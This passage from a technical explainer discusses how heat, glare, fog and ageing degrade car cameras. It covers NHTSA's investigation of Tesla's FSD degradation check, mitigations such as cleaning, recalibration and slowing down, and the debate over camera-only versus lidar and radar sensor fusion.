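The limit should also depend on what the detector can still find, because an image's appearance is not a reliable guide to whether the detector will miss objects. Engineers can use the paired tests described earlier to degrade images step by step, then set the limit below the level of degradation at which misses start to rise.

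### Tesla's degradation check

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) includes a check that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver. The US road safety agency NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility on 17 October 2024. At that point, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covered about 2.4 million vehicles and described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to the conditions.

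On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the final step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It defines the alleged defect more narrowly than before, as the check's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

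In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The case began with four crashes, and NHTSA learned of more from Tesla's answers. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The causes were glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's documents do not attribute any of the nine crashes to a hot, worn or broken camera, so the case shows a failure to detect poor images, not a hardware defect. It is still relevant to hot and ageing cameras because low sun can wash out much of an image, a far larger change than a few dozen extra electrons per pixel. A check that misses such glare is unlikely to detect the extra electrons unless it measures the dark signal separately.

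Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The documents also do not include how many times the check warned a driver in time to prevent a crash.

Tesla began developing an update to the check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency also added six newer incidents to its analysis.

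#### What the regulator asked for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. NHTSA asks for the thresholds and the counts of correct alerts, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the check, which are the figures needed to draw up the table above for the real system. It also asks how long the check takes to recognise a poor view, how soon an alert follows, and whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking made the system miss more.

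Another request concerns a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public. If false alarms were annoying drivers, the change would reduce the annoyance but also make correct warnings easier to miss.

NHTSA also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) predicts that the document shows radar catching situations that cameras miss. The contents are not public, so this prediction may be right, but it is a guess based on the title.

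#### Tesla's response

According to the NHTSA document that closed the first phase of the case, Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates degradation from glare. If the term means that the network receives raw pixel values, this could preserve contrast that tone mapping would remove. It could not recover detail from pixels that are already saturated, or undo light scattering from fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

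Tesla has also posted that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has posted that it can operate in all conditions. In the July letter, NHTSA lists both posts and asks Tesla whether each claim is accurate.

Much of what Tesla has told NHTSA is confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that disclosure would help competitors improve their technology and let malicious people smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later set of answers has no public version. Outsiders therefore know NHTSA's criticisms in some detail but not Tesla's defence, which is a reason to be careful about judging the case before it ends.

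Tesla's responses to the July requests were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the crashes, the alerts and unnecessary braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case.

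### Correcting the image and cleaning the glass

When a check finds a problem, the mildest response is to correct the image. The ISP can subtract a dark frame for the current temperature, replace newly defective pixels and strengthen its noise reduction, which also removes some detail. The car can also lower the detection threshold while the sensor is hot. In the earlier example, heat reduced a pedestrian's average score by 0.04. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.46 restores the original margin but causes more false alarms.

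Recalibration corrects for a camera that points slightly off target. Software can estimate the error from lane markings and other straight lines, then shift the image to compensate. The size of the correction is worth recording, because if it grows steadily from month to month, the bracket is probably loosening. Recalibration will mask the problem until the correction reaches its limit.

Cleaning and heating remove dirt, ice and condensation. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes an automated sensor-cleaning system with heating elements, designed so that the cars can keep operating in winter without pulling over. Neither cleaning nor heating removes scratches. A heater close to the image sensor also increases dark current, so it should switch off once the glass is clear.

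### Replacing the camera

Replacement intervals are hard to set without data on how cameras age. Suppose cameras reach the end of their useful life after 12 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years. If the carmaker replaces them all at 10 years, 16% will already have been unfit for use for some time. Replacing them at 8 years cuts this to 2%, but discards many cameras with years of use left. Measuring each camera at its annual service would avoid most of this waste, and the workshop could inspect the windscreen at the same time.

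Recalls are a poor guide to how often perception cameras wear out. The best-known camera recalls involve reversing cameras, where drivers notice a blank or frozen picture immediately and complain. Drivers don't see the images sent to a pedestrian detector, so if those images slowly lose contrast, the owner may notice only that the car brakes a little later than it used to. A camera that shuts down in the heat leaves an error code, but a gradual loss of image quality is recorded only if the car runs the checks above.

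### Training for poor images

A carmaker can also train the detector on degraded images, but in the experiments described earlier, such training sometimes made a network less accurate on normal images or its steering less smooth. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how common degraded images are. Suppose training on images from hot cameras cuts the share of pedestrians the detector misses when the camera is hot from 10% to 5%, but raises the share it misses in normal conditions from 0.10% to 0.15%. The detector then misses fewer pedestrians overall only if the camera is hot at more than about 1% of crossings. The carmaker could keep two detectors and switch between them by temperature, which avoids the loss in normal conditions but relies on the thermometer to select the right detector.

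### Slowing down or stopping

If the image stays poor, the car can reduce its speed until it can stop within the distance at which it still detects pedestrians reliably. With a reaction time of t and a deceleration of a, the highest safe speed v for a detection distance d satisfies

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = d$$

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can travel at up to about 83 km/h and still stop in time if it detects obstacles at 50 metres. If heat and blur reduce the detection distance to 35 metres, the limit falls to 68 km/h, and at 20 metres it falls to 49 km/h. Waymo says its cars already adjust their speed and braking when they detect poor grip, and a carmaker could do the same when the camera's view is poor. A car that slows far below the surrounding traffic creates a different risk, so slowing down works better in a city than on a motorway.

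Stopping is the last resort, and the car must still perceive enough of its surroundings to find a safe place. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports on a talk in which Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov showed a car with a tree branch caught on its sensors. The wipers could not remove it, so the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. A car with only cameras would need another camera with a clear view of the same area.

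A driver-assistance system can instead hand control back to the driver, but this works only if the driver is ready, and a yellow warning on a screen will not wake a sleeping driver. In October 2026, a Tesla struck a parked police car in California, and its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active. Nothing yet links the crash to poor visibility.

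### The dispute over cameras alone

Dolgov said in the same talk that cameras alone are a reasonable choice for matching human performance or building an assistance product, since people drive with their eyes. But he argues that for a driverless car that has to be much safer than a person, "weak sensing" makes the safety curve flatten "way too early", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). Like his colleague Daniel Rosenband, he expects the last steps to be the hardest, with each further nine of reliability taking roughly ten times as much effort as the one before.

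His examples include a dust storm in Phoenix where the camera image shows almost nothing while lidar detects a pedestrian at the roadside. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so darkness and low sun affect them far less. He also said the sensors are "not backups to each other", because the software combines their data into one view. But Waymo (2026) calls lidar and radar "necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. Both descriptions can be true if the system normally uses all three sensors and can continue for a while without one of them.

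Such examples show that cameras sometimes fail where lidar works, but not how often this happens or at what point camera safety levels off. Dolgov also chose them to defend his own company's design.

One of Musk's arguments for Tesla's approach is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same. People show that driving by sight is possible, but a camera behind a scratched windscreen is not equivalent to an eye, and a driver can lower the sun visor or lean to look past a dirty patch. In October 2026, Musk acknowledged that Tesla's cameras have difficulty detecting small, dark animals on grey asphalt at night, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. A pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk poses the same problem.

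The cost argument is stronger. Cameras are cheaper than lidar, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that serving the American ride-hailing market alone would require millions of vehicles. If a cheap system is safer than human drivers, it could prevent more crashes than a better one that few people can afford. Dolgov replies that the price of lidar is falling quickly.

Crash records cannot yet settle the matter. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that Tesla has logged 380,000 miles without a driver and Waymo 220 million. Even if Tesla had no serious-injury crashes in those miles, the rule of three would only show that its rate is below about 8 per million miles, a limit about 50 times the rate that Waymo calculates for human drivers in Los Angeles. Waymo has plenty of miles, but its record is for the whole vehicle and does not isolate lidar's contribution.

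### When a second sensor helps

Musk's most technical argument is that adding sensors can make a car less safe. In 2025, Electrek quoted him as using the term "sensor contention" for the problem of which sensor to trust when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. He has also said that Tesla's cameras became so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. In private messages that Electrek later published, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. His objection is therefore mainly to ordinary radar.

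A simple distance estimate shows when he is right. Suppose the camera's estimate has a standard error of 2 metres and the radar's has one of 6 metres, with independent errors. The best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, and its standard error is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/2^2 + 1/6^2}} \approx 1.9 \text{ metres}$$

The noisy radar still helps a little. But if the software simply averages the two sensors' estimates, it gives the radar too much weight, and the error is √(2² + 6²)/2, or about 3.2 metres, which is worse than the camera alone.

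The same calculation shows why the camera still needs monitoring when the system also has a radar. If glare raises the camera's error to 10 metres and the system detects this, the best combination of the two sensors has an error of 5.1 metres. If the system keeps the old weights, 90% for the camera and 10% for the radar, the error is 9.0 metres, hardly better than with the camera alone.

Detection involves a similar choice. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but responds to the false alarms of both. If it waits until both report one, it avoids most false alarms but misses every obstacle that either sensor misses. Musk is right that disagreement between sensors causes problems, but a car with several overlapping cameras also has to resolve disagreements, so removing radar only reduces the problem.

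For a pedestrian whom the camera misses, two things have to go right. The other sensor has to register the pedestrian, with probability s, and the system has to act on that evidence although the camera reports nothing, with probability u. The share of camera misses that remain is

$$1 - su$$

If lidar registers 95% of the pedestrians the camera misses and the system acts on 90% of those reports, about 15% of the camera's misses remain. If the system acts on only half of the reports, 53% remain. In thick fog, lidar may register only 30% of these pedestrians, and then 73% of the misses remain even if the system acts on 90% of the reports. In FADE's tests of Apollo, camera noise and blur led to safety violations despite a working lidar, which suggests that the share of lidar reports a system acts on can be well below 100%.

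An engineer can measure both probabilities by replaying recorded drives in which lidar registered a pedestrian. The engineer removes that pedestrian from the camera detector's output, leaves the lidar data unchanged, and counts how often the car would still have braked. The test should use pedestrians who gave the weakest lidar returns, such as those in dark clothing at long range, because the camera is also most likely to miss them.
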